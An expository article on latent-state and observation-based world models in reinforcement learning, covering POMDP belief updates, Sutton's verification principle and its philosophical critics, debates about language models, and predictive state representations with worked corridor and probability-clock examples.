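# Observation-grounded and latent-state world models in reinforcement learning

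## Agents, observations and hidden state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program that plays a video game or the controller of a robot arm, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each time step the agent takes an *action* and receives an *observation*, which is what its sensors deliver at that step. Some agents also have a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, and can use it to try out a plan before acting on it.

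A world model needs a description of the agent's current situation to predict from, and researchers have built that description in different ways. Some describe the situation by what the agent can expect to observe next. Others assume that hidden states of the world produce the observations, and have the agent infer those states. Still others keep only the information that helps predict reward. The choice affects what an agent can represent and which goals it can be given.

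### Rewards, policies and values

A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. An agent that cared only about the next reward would do badly at anything that takes preparation, so the usual target is the *return*, which adds up all later rewards and shrinks each one according to how far off it lies:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17 steps away. A discount below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the agent never stops. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step.

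In the simplest setting, the agent sees everything relevant. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard definition of a *Markov decision process* (MDP) for this setting. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a transition kernel $T(s,a,s')$, which is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the key assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier states don't help predict the next state or the reward.

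A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be a plain map from states to actions. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. It obeys a recursion, the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s')$$

In words, a state is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average worth of the states that may follow. For the best possible policy, the equation takes the maximum over actions:

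$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

### A corridor with a load

*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, collecting items from an endless pile at the left end and dropping them off at the right end. It can carry one item at a time. Its only actions are "left" and "right", which always move it one cell unless an end wall blocks it. Each pickup and each drop-off happens automatically and earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.95.

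Five cells and two load statuses make ten states. The loaded states are $L_1$ to $L_5$, counting cells from the left, and the unloaded states are $U_1$ to $U_5$. The agent is still unloaded when it reaches the loading end, in $U_1$. Any action there earns the pick-up reward and leaves it loaded, so a step to the right takes it to $L_2$. Likewise, any action in $L_5$, at the other end, earns the drop-off reward and leaves the agent unloaded.

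If the agent can see its state, the best policy is to shuttle back and forth, which earns a reward on every fourth step, so $V^*(L_5) = 1/(1-0.95^4) \approx 5.39$. This value satisfies the Bellman equation. Stepping left from $L_5$ earns 1 and leads to $U_4$. Since $U_4$ is three steps short of the next reward, its value is $0.95^3 \times 5.39 \approx 4.62$, and $1 + 0.95 \times 4.62 \approx 5.39$.

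In the middle cell, $L_3$ and $U_3$ are both two steps away from a reward and worth about 4.87, but the loaded agent should go right and the unloaded agent should go left. A description that kept only the optimal value would therefore merge two situations that require opposite moves.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In the actual problem, the agent sees much less. Its sensor reads "loading" at the left end, "unloading" at the right end, and "travel" in all three cells between them. It has no sensor for the load.

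A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models an environment whose state the agent cannot fully observe. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Transitions, rewards and observations all depend on the state, but it is now a *latent state*, a variable in the model that the agent never observes directly and has to infer. The agent infers it from its *history*, the sequence of its actions and observations so far.

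A policy that uses only the latest observation fails here, because "travel" requires opposite moves depending on the load. Remembering the whole history would be enough, but the history grows without limit. The classical remedy is the *belief state*, a probability distribution over latent states given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a correctly computed belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the rest of the agent's past adds no information about the current state.

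The agent can also update its belief step by step, without going back over old data. If its belief was $b$, and it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) splits the calculation into two steps. The prediction step applies the transition kernel to the old belief by summing over $s$. The update step then incorporates the observation by multiplying by $O$ and dividing by the total.

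In the corridor, the agent starts with a probability of 1/10 on each of the ten states. It moves right and observes "travel".

| State | Before | After moving right | After observing "travel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| $U_1$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| $L_2$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| $U_2$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| $L_3$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| $U_3$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| $L_4$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| $U_4$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
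| $L_5$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $U_5$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

$L_2$ gets a double share in the third column because the agent always leaves the loading cell loaded, so both states of that cell lead there. The observation "travel" then rules out the two end cells, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.6, gives the last column. The probability that the agent is loaded has risen from 1/2 at the start to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3.

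A second step to the right followed by "travel" raises the probability to 3/4. After a third, the agent is certain it is in $L_4$, because only an agent that began in the first cell can walk right three times and still be short of the end. The agent can therefore work out its load from its past actions and observations, even though no sensor reports it.

Such certainty requires moves that never fail. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, where each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The third cell is the goal and the only one the agent can recognise. The agent starts out equally likely to be in any of the other three. After two moves east without reaching the goal, it assigns a probability of 0.736 to the easternmost cell, 0.164 to the second and 0.100 to the first. Until it sees the goal, it cannot rule out any of the three.

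Exact belief states are rarely practical outside small problems. Murphy calls computing them and the corresponding best policy "wildly intractable". Practitioners often give the agent its last few observations instead, or train a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers forward from step to step and can in principle retain information from the distant past. A fixed window of recent observations and actions can fail even in the corridor, because an agent that moves around the middle cells for long enough loses track of whether it is loaded. Yet Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, who studied an earlier version of the problem in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013, first published in 1999), found that a controller needs only two memory nodes. The agent goes to load in one node and to unload in the other, and it switches between them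 at the ends of the corridor.

### Differences that no future observation reveals

The agent can learn about its load from its past, but not from future observations. Each observation depends only on the current cell, and the next cell depends only on the current cell and the action. If a loaded and an unloaded agent start in the same cell and take the same actions, they pass through the same cells and receive the same observations, however long they continue.

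Two states are *observationally equivalent* when no future sequence of actions and observations can tell them apart. Formally, $s$ and $s'$ are equivalent if, for every sequence of actions $a_1 \dots a_k$ and every sequence of observations $o_1 \dots o_k$,

$$\Pr(o_1 \dots o_k \mid s, a_1 \dots a_k) = \Pr(o_1 \dots o_k \mid s', a_1 \dots a_k)$$

Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) study this relation, which they call trace equivalence, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Trace equivalence groups the ten corridor states into five pairs, one for each cell.

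The definition also applies to whole models. If the load is removed from the corridor model and only the five cells are kept, the resulting five-state model gives every sequence of observations the same probability as the ten-state model. An agent that learned only from its observations could therefore never discover that the load exists. The belief update above recovered the load because the model already contained it, along with the rule that the agent always leaves the first cell loaded.

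Past observations give no information about some hidden differences either. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proves that, after the first step, a belief state gives two latent states equal probability, whatever the agent has seen, if they produce the same observations with the same probabilities and the process enters them with the same probability from every earlier state. For example, the two states might differ only in the result of a hidden fair coin that someone flips afresh at every step and that affects nothing. The load meets the condition on observations but not the one on entry, because a step to the right out of the first cell always leads to $L_2$ rather than $U_2$.

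All of this assumes that the agent does not observe its reward. If it did, it could tell whether it had been loaded by whether it received a reward at the right end. The formal definitions that Castro and colleagues use include rewards in trajectories, which makes the loaded and unloaded states distinguishable. Baisero and Amato argue for keeping reward out of the observations, because rewards are a device for ranking behaviours and designers often have them available during training but not once the agent is in use. That seems the better convention for asking what an agent can know through its sensors, so from here on "observation" excludes reward unless the text says otherwise.

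### Three anchors for a state

In a POMDP, "state" refers to something in the world. But an agent also has its own state, the internal summary it uses to choose actions. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012; first published in 2004) requires a model's state to be a sufficient statistic of the history. This requirement does not specify what the summary must be sufficient for or what its parts refer to.

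A state can be defined by the future observations it predicts. Singh and colleagues even define the system itself by the probabilities of all its possible futures, given the agent's actions. On this view, two histories that lead to the same predictions put the agent in the same state, and the corridor has only five fully specified situations to tell apart.

An agent's state can also be based on supposed hidden causes. The modeller, or a learning algorithm, posits latent states that produce the observations, and the agent's state is a belief about them or a learned substitute for that belief. This state can represent the load if the modeller or the algorithm includes the load in the model. The latent variables in a learned model need careful interpretation. Zhu distinguishes the true state of the environment from the vector that a network computes from the history, and does not assume that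 the two correspond one to one.

The last anchor is reward and value. The basic idea is *bisimulation*, which treats two states as the same if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are also treated as the same. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) applies this to histories, and notes that the coarsest such grouping loses nothing needed for optimal control. In the corridor, the grouping keeps all ten states separate, because for any two of them, some sequence of actions earns different rewards. Bisimulation can be coarser than a grouping by observations. If the corridor had a visible lamp that switched between red and green at every step and affected nothing else, an agent anchored to future observations would have to keep track of the colour, while one anchored to reward could ignore it.

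### Definition, training signal and goal

Three questions about an agent are easy to confuse: what defines its state, what signal trains that state, and what its goal is defined over. The anchors above are answers to the first.

The training signal can vary while the form of the state stays the same. Murphy sorts world models by whether they learn to predict observations, rewards, values, the agent's policy, or the model's own later internal states. A recurrent network in the corridor might have an internal vector large enough to store the load. If its training error measures only how well it predicts the next observation, forgetting the load does not increase the error. If the error also covers reward, forgetting the load produces mistakes at both ends of the corridor. Both networks have the same kind of latent state, but only the second is trained in a way that favors storing the load there.

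In a POMDP the reward function is defined over latent states, so the designer can reward unloading itself. The agent cannot see those states, so it plans by averaging the reward over its belief, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn a reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model and so matches the true probabilities, which is a substantial assumption when the agent has to learn its model.

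A designer can also define the goal over what the agent receives. The *reward hypothesis*, which Murphy traces to Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. The designer can also define the goal over histories. "Reach the unloading end, having visited the loading end since the last time" identifies the drop-offs once the agent has visited either end, without mentioning a load. A goal defined only over the agent's current predictions of future observations cannot identify the drop-offs, because the load does not affect any of those predictions.

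## Sutton's verification principle

A designer can write the load into a model of the corridor so the agent can work out whether it is carrying an item. But if the designer got the loading rule wrong, no observation would reveal the mistake. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, has argued since 2001 that AI systems should not depend on knowledge they cannot check. He set out the argument in three short notes written between 12 and 15 November of that year.

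### The argument of November 2001

Any system that holds a great deal of knowledge will have some of it wrong, and in the first note Sutton (2001) asks whether people or the machine should be responsible for correcting it. At the time people were, and Sutton thought this could not scale, because a manually tuned system cannot outgrow what a few programmers can hold in their heads. The third note, *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), gives early chess programs as an example. Their programmers wrote rules for what to play in each kind of position. The rules interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair, and programs that searched through possible moves soon overtook the rule-based ones.

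This premise generalises from experience and has exceptions. The contributors to an encyclopedia, for example, maintain far more knowledge than any of them could remember. In the second note, Sutton (2001) discusses the nearest equivalent in AI, CYC, a large hand-built database of facts. He observes that the people who enter facts into such a database struggle to use the same categories with the same meanings. His case is strongest for the detailed, changing knowledge that a robot needs to get around a building, and weaker for facts such as "Springfield is the capital of Illinois", which people can keep correct with little effort.

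If people cannot maintain an AI's knowledge, the AI has to, so it must be able to detect when that knowledge is wrong. Sutton's Verification Principle holds that an AI can build up and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". A system may be able to verify only some of what it knows. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, checked each candidate move by searching ahead, but it never assessed its scoring function, which people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, improved its own scoring function. Neither program checked the rules of its game. That does no harm in chess, but an office robot bringing Leslie a bagel has no given rules from which to predict whether she will be in her office.

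The next premise is that an agent can check its knowledge of the world only against its own experience. Sutton mostly assumes this in the 2001 notes and argues for it in a later set of slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*. There he says that an agent gets information about the world only through its sensors and affects the world only through its actions, so it has nothing else to check its knowledge against. He exempts mathematics, which is true in any world. The premise is hard to deny, but it rules out less than it seems to, because reading an encyclopedia and asking a colleague are also experiences.

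A robot needs a lot of knowledge and skill to check even a simple statement against experience. "There is a book on the table" is easy to enter into a database, but Sutton points out that to verify it, a robot would need to know something about what it would see and feel if it picked the book up. Testing "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" takes routines for finding the stairs, opening doors, getting past people on the way and recognising the lunchroom.

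A robot may have a routine that reliably takes it downstairs and still be unable to tell whether it has reached the lunchroom. Sutton thought most robots of the time had this problem. Their knowledge was *grounded*, meaning connected to sensing and acting, but they could not correct it. If a robot labelled something a doorway and then failed to get through, the failure did not change how it recognised doorways. Sutton proposed attaching a test to that knowledge. For example, a robot that can try to sit down and measure how well that went can get better at recognising things to sit on without anyone labelling chairs for it.

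The conclusion is that designers should express an AI's knowledge as predictions about its experience. Sutton doesn't state this explicitly in the November notes, but a year earlier he had described much of mental activity as making predictions (Sutton, 2000). The slides use the slogan "to know is to predict experience". Predictive state representations apply the idea to the agent's state, and general value functions, which Sutton, Modayil and colleagues used in *Horde* (2011), apply it to knowledge more broadly.

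This last step does not strictly follow. Knowledge must yield predictions if experience is to test it, but it need not consist of them. A POMDP models latent states, yet it gives a probability for every next observation, which an agent can compare with what it then observes. The argument therefore counts only against hidden variables that make no difference to any observation. Stating knowledge as predictions still has an advantage, because each piece of knowledge then comes with its own test.

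### Maintenance, knowledge and meaning

Sutton's statements on verification vary in strength. The 2001 principle is an engineering claim about maintenance, that people will have to look after whatever a system cannot check. It leaves open whether the unchecked thing is true. In the slides, Sutton makes a claim about knowledge itself, that "everything we know about the world is a fact about our experience". He also seems to make a claim about meaning. He says in the slides that experience has meaning only through its relationship to other experience, and in the second 2001 note he treats the test attached to a statement as specifying what the statement really means. Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, read the wider research programme as locating meaning in predictions, and they dispute that view.

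These claims have different implications for beliefs about the distant past. Suppose a robot believes that a flood covered a valley ten thousand years ago. It can predict that it will find a layer of silt if it digs, and revise its belief if it finds none. If erosion has removed every trace, the robot can never correct a mistake about the flood, and this is all the maintenance claim implies. The claim about knowledge is harder to defend, because it implies that even a robot that has found the silt knows only about the silt and not about the flood that explains it. The claim about meaning is very hard to accept, since it implies that "there was a flood" and "there was no flood" no longer differ in meaning once the traces have gone.

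Unobservable causes often pass the test through their observable effects. For example, an agent can check its belief in a magnet under a table by moving a compass across the top. The load in the corridor has no such effects. If the agent's gripper wears out and starts dropping items halfway along, every observation stays the same, so the agent still believes it is loaded and a person has to correct the model, as the maintenance claim predicts. But it seems harsh to say that the agent did not know it was loaded while the gripper still worked. "Loaded" and "unloaded" also surely differ in meaning in the middle cells, where they require opposite moves. Sutton has a partial answer, because he counts reward as part of sensation, and a missing reward at the unloading end would expose the problem. That does not help with causes that affect neither observations nor reward.

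General laws cover more cases than any agent can test. "Metals expand when heated" applies to every piece of metal, past or future. An agent can maintain this law with partial checks, by heating another piece and revising the law if the piece does not expand. But if all the agent's knowledge is about its own experience, it does not know that the law applies to metal it will never encounter. The claim about meaning restricts the law itself to the agent's experience, so two agents with different experiences would mean different things by the same sentence.

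Even the maintenance claim depends on a good choice of test. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) compared two learned predictions of a robotic arm's elbow angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. The first rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The second only followed the current angle, yet its measured error was lower. A system that judged its knowledge by that error alone would keep the second prediction, even though it did not anticipate the movement. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy is not enough to make a prediction knowledge. Someone therefore has to choose the error measure even for an agent that maintains itself, and a poor choice can lead the agent to discard the better prediction.

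### The positivists and Quine

The claim about meaning has a well-known precedent in logical positivism, a movement that grew out of a circle of philosophers in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. According to the encyclopedia entry *Verifiability Principle*, the positivists held that a sentence has factual meaning only if observation could in principle show it to be true or false, or at least probable to some degree. Another entry, *Verification principle*, explains that early versions required conclusive proof from a finite set of observations. This excluded scientific laws, so the positivists loosened the criterion.

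In his 2001 principle, Sutton wants the machine to check a sentence with its own sensors and routines, which is stricter than the positivists' requirement that somebody could check it in principle. He is much milder about sentences that fail the test. The positivists called them meaningless, but on the maintenance claim, a sentence the machine cannot check is only a burden on the people who run the system.

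The best-known objection to the positivists came from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine (1951), in *The Verification Theory and Reductionism*, describes their theory as the view that a statement's meaning is the method of confirming or disconfirming it by experience. He objects that statements about the world can be tested against experience only in groups. Suppose the robot goes down one floor, expecting a lunchroom, and does not recognise one. The belief about the route may be wrong, but the robot may also have miscounted the floors, its recogniser may have failed, or someone may have moved the tables out for the day. The failed test shows that at least one of the robot's assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

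This weakens the claim about meaning most, because a statement that has no confirming experiences of its own cannot get its meaning from them. It also complicates the claim about knowledge, because beliefs pass or fail a test as a group. The maintenance claim still holds, but maintenance becomes harder because the agent has to decide which belief to change and may need further tests to find out.

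Predictions about raw signals largely escape the objection. Testing "If I run this routine, my touch sensor will fire within ten seconds" relies on few other beliefs, which is an advantage of Sutton's approach. The difficulty returns when we try to specify which of these predictions together amount to "there is a book on the table". Sutton calls the distance between experience and ordinary knowledge the "abstraction gap", and he acknowledges in his slides that it is large.

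### Language models

The systems that Sutton criticised in 2001 relied on people to enter facts. Large language models learn from text that people have written, by predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argues that this does not give them a world model, because they learn what a person would say rather than what would happen. In his view, an agent's knowledge should be about its own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, so that the agent can check it against that stream. He sees no equivalent check for a language model in ordinary use, because it receives no information about what the right thing to say was.

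Patel replied that predicting the next token is itself a prediction, and that training updates the model when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. Both points are partly right. During training, the model's guess is checked against the word that actually came next. But that word shows that people write "birds have wings", Sutton's 2001 example of an unverified database entry, not that birds have wings. The text also includes records of what happened when people tried things, however, and a model has to learn something about the world to predict those well.

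Sutton also said that a language model is never surprised in any meaningful sense, because an unexpected reply does not change it. Patel pointed out that models often detect partway through a maths problem that an approach is failing, and start again. That is a kind of self-correction, but it normally lasts only as long as the conversation, because the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

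A stronger reply is that developers can train a language model on tasks with checkable answers. They let it attempt a maths problem or a program, check the result automatically, and reinforce whatever worked. Patel noted that a model trained to solve such problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the method should not extend to other domains. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because finding a proof means working out the consequences of given rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

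By 2026 Sutton had conceded a good deal to this reply. On 31 May he posted a speech, "AI Creativity and Discovery", with a comment, quoted in Andreessen (2026), that in a sense generative AI cannot make novel discoveries if it learns only by supervised learning, meaning training on examples of what to produce. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones, because something new "flickers away and is lost" if nobody recognises its value. On this argument, a purely generative model falls short because it does not evaluate what it produces.

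Evaluation can come from a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs, so Sutton credited several systems with "true creativity and true discovery", among them AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) argues that these examples refute the part of his verdict about language models. That is right for language models as people now build and use them, since many come with tests, tools and further training. The examples don't refute his point about imitation alone. The investor Marc Andreessen replied differently, saying that nobody had a good definition of "novel" or "discovery" before AI. Sutton's account does define discovery, although someone still has to say what counts as good.

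Sutton's own examples from 2001 make it hard to dismiss checkable tasks. He praised TD-Gammon for assessing its own scoring function, even though people had supplied the rules of the game. A language model that learns from whether its programs pass their tests verifies its knowledge in much the same way. However, the tests may show that a program works without showing that the model's explanation of it is true, and many questions have no such test. People also have to write most of the tests and keep them correct, which brings back some of the burden that Sutton wanted to remove.

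His later remarks put more weight on what happens after training. According to *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning") (金, 2026), he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that language models have no goals and cannot check facts for themselves. In August he returned to the 2001 question in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, recorded with the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab. He said the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people did a lot of work on the model after its main training and then froze it.

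The hosts objected that assistants already remember things about their users, and that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, updates the weights of its autocomplete model from use. Javed accepted Cursor's model as a case of continual learning but thought it inefficient, because it pools data from many users before each update and so cannot learn something specific from a single user. He also had no objection to extensive training beforehand, so the disagreement is narrower than the 2025 interview suggested.

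Javed applied the same reasoning to simulators. If people build the simulator an agent learns in, its errors remain until people notice them. He would rather the agent learn a model of the world from its own experience, because it can then correct the model when a prediction fails.

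## Predictive state representations

An agent that corrects its model whenever a prediction fails could use predictions as its state. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed a model of this kind, the *predictive state representation* (PSR). In a PSR, the agent describes its situation with a list of probabilities instead of a latent state. Each is the probability of one possible outcome of actions the agent could take.

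### Tests and the system-dynamics matrix

A *test* $t = a^1o^1 \dots a^ko^k$ is a possible future sequence of actions and observations. Its probability given a history $h$ is

$$p(t \mid h) = \Pr(o^1 \dots o^k \mid h, a^1 \dots a^k)$$

A test's prediction is the probability that the agent will get the test's observations if it takes the test's actions, regardless of how likely it is to choose them. In the corridor, "right, travel, left, loading" is the test of stepping right and seeing "travel", then stepping left and seeing "loading". It succeeds only from the first cell, so an agent that is equally likely to be in any of the five cells gives it a probability of 0.2.

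Singh and colleagues arrange all these probabilities in an infinite table, the *system-dynamics matrix*, with a row for every history and a column for every test. The first row, for the empty history, determines all the others because $p(t \mid h) = p(ht)/p(h)$, where $ht$ is the history followed by the test.

The columns can be redundant too. The *rank* of the matrix is the largest number of columns one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is a finite number $k$, pick $k$ such columns. Their tests are the *core tests* $q_1, \dots, q_k$. Every other column is a weighted sum of the core columns, and because each column runs through all histories, the same weights work for every history:

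$$p(t \mid h) = m_{t,1}\,p(q_1 \mid h) + \cdots + m_{t,k}\,p(q_k \mid h)$$

A model that uses this rule is a *linear* PSR, and its state is the list of core probabilities. An agent that knows those $k$ numbers can compute the probability of any other test, however long. A system usually has many sets of core tests, but the smallest sets all have $k$ members. If the rank is infinite, no finite linear PSR fits the system exactly.

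When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it needs a new probability for each core test. The definition of conditional probability supplies it:

$$p(q_i \mid hao) = \frac{p(aoq_i \mid h)}{p(ao \mid h)}$$

The numerator is the probability of a longer test, in which the agent takes $a$, observes $o$ and then runs $q_i$. The denominator is the probability of the one-step test $ao$. Both are weighted sums of the current probabilities of the core tests, so the agent can update its state without reprocessing its history. The model needs to store weights only for the one-step tests and for the core tests with one step added at the front.

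### Five predictions for ten states

Baisero and Amato found five core tests for the corridor. Suppose the agent starts with an equal chance of being in each cell, then steps right and sees "travel", as in the earlier belief calculation.

| Core test | Succeeds from cells | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, loading | 1, 2 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| right, travel | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| right, unloading | 4, 5 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
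| right, travel, left, loading | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| left, travel, right, travel | 3, 4 | 0.4 | 2/3 |

The column of cells only makes the example easier to follow, and the model does not use it. For example, to predict "left, travel", the agent takes the probability of "right, travel", subtracts that of "left, loading" and adds that of "right, unloading". At the start this gives 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is correct because the test succeeds from three of the five cells.

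After moving right and seeing "travel", which it had given a probability of 0.6, the agent updates its predictions. The new probability of "left, loading" is the old probability of "right, travel, left, loading", which is itself a core test, divided by 0.6. That is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The new probability of "right, travel" is the old probability of seeing "travel" twice in a row while moving right, also divided by 0.6. That sequence succeeds from the same cells as "left, loading", so its old probability was 0.4 and the result is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

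The same step raised the probability of being loaded from 1/2 to 2/3 in the belief state, but nothing in the predictive state corresponds to that change. An agent that has walked three steps right from the loading end and one that has just stepped left from the unloading end are both in the fourth cell. Only the first is carrying an item, but both have the predictive state (0, 0, 1, 0, 1).

Replacing ten states with five predictions does not make the model more efficient here, because the corridor model without the load also has only five states.

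### How PSRs compare with POMDPs

Every finite POMDP has a linear PSR with no more core tests than the POMDP has latent states. To see why, take a POMDP with $n$ states. The probability of a test is an average of its probabilities from each state, weighted by the agent's belief:

$$p(t \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\,p(t \mid s)$$

The system-dynamics matrix is therefore the product of a matrix of beliefs with $n$ columns and a matrix with $n$ rows that gives the probability of each test from each state, so its rank is at most $n$.

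Littman and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the core tests when the POMDP is known. It starts with the one-step tests and keeps each one whose probabilities across the states are not a weighted sum of the probabilities for tests already kept. It then adds a step to the front of each kept test, checks the longer tests in the same way, and stops when none of them pass. It finds at most $n$ tests, none longer than $n$ steps.

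PSRs also cover systems in which no fixed number of recent steps is enough to predict the future. Littman and colleagues give an example with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves one place left or right at random and always produces a 0. "Reset" jumps to the far right and produces a 1 only if the system was already there. After a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. The probability is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2, so the number of floats since the last reset always matters. A linear PSR needs five core tests for this system. With a nonlinear update rule, two are enough, because two successive values identify the place in the sequence. Singh and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a register of $k$ bits with only one bit visible, where a linear PSR needs $2^k$ core tests and a nonlinear one needs $k+1$.

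The converse of the main result is false, because some systems have a small linear PSR but no finite POMDP. The best-known example, from Jaeger's *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (2000), has no actions. A POMDP without a choice of action is a *hidden Markov model*, which can be run with one matrix for each possible observation. After each observation, one multiplies the current belief by the matching matrix and rescales the result to sum to 1. The matrix entries come from probabilities, so none is negative. Jaeger's *observable operator models* work in the same way but allow negative entries, as long as no sequence of observations has a negative probability.

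Singh and colleagues proved that, without actions, a $k$-dimensional observable operator model is equivalent to a linear PSR with $k$ core tests. With actions, PSRs are more general than the version of Jaeger's model whose state consists of predictions. That version requires all tests to use the same actions, so it fails when telling some situations apart requires one action and telling others apart requires a different one.

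### The probability clock

Jaeger's *probability clock* produces a string of a's and b's, and its state consists of three numbers. Each b returns it to its starting state. Each a turns the state vector by one radian (about 57 degrees) around a fixed axis and halves its length, before the usual rescaling. Working through Jaeger's matrices gives the probability of another a after $t$ a's in a row:

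$$P(a \mid a^t) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{3 + \sin(t+1) + \cos(t+1)}{3 + \sin t + \cos t}$$

The probability starts at 0.55, drops to 0.31 after two a's, rises to 0.79 after five, and then drops again. A full turn takes $2\pi$ steps, about 6.28. No whole number of steps makes a whole number of turns, so the clock never returns exactly to an earlier position unless a b resets it.

No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce this. In such a model, a belief is a list of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, so the possible beliefs form a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Translating the beliefs into states of the clock keeps the sides flat. If we rescale those states to lie in one plane perpendicular to the axis, the region becomes a polygon, and each *a* turns it by one radian around a centre. The turned polygon must fit inside the original, because updating a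 valid belief always gives a valid belief.

The corner farthest from the centre moves with each turn to a new point at the same distance, which must also lie in the polygon. The only points of the polygon that far from the centre are corners. Since the moving point never lands in the same place twice, the polygon would need infinitely many corners, and the model would need infinitely many hidden states.

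The difference comes from the negative entries. Jaeger notes that any observable operator model without negative entries has an equivalent hidden Markov model, and so does any with only two dimensions. The difference may matter less in practice, since Jaeger estimates that a reasonable approximation to the clock needs at least six hidden states, which is not many. However, he points out that if each a turns the state by an exact fraction of a full turn, a hidden Markov model may exist but need far more states than the clock has dimensions, with no upper limit.

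Negative entries also make it hard to know whether a model is valid. Twelve years after publishing his probability clock, Jaeger (2012) reported in *An improved probability clock* that his recipe gives negative "probabilities" for some other angles. The published clock was valid, and a different starting vector fixes the other cases, but nobody had noticed the problem before Mingjie Zhao pointed it out.

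### Learning a PSR from data

An agent without a POMDP to start from has to learn its PSR from experience. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) divides this task into a *discovery problem*, finding the core tests, and a *learning problem*, estimating the weights and the initial state. Early methods searched through possible tests. According to *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (Hamilton, Fard and Pineau, 2013), the worst-case computation for this search grows exponentially with the length of the training sequences.

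*Spectral methods* avoid the search. The learner picks many more tests and histories than it needs and uses counts to estimate how often each history occurs and is followed by each test. These estimates form a finite piece of the system-dynamics matrix, with the entries for each history weighted by how common that history is. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the matrix. The learner uses positions along those directions as the state and discards the rest, which is mostly noise if the number of directions is right. To get the update rule, the learner counts again with one action and observation inserted between the history and the test, and fits the second set of counts to the first by linear regression.

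Jaeger works through a small example with a 20-letter string made up of two distinct letters. He counts how often each letter follows itself and the other, then repeats the count with one letter in between. Multiplying the second table by the inverse of the first gives the matrices of a two-dimensional model.

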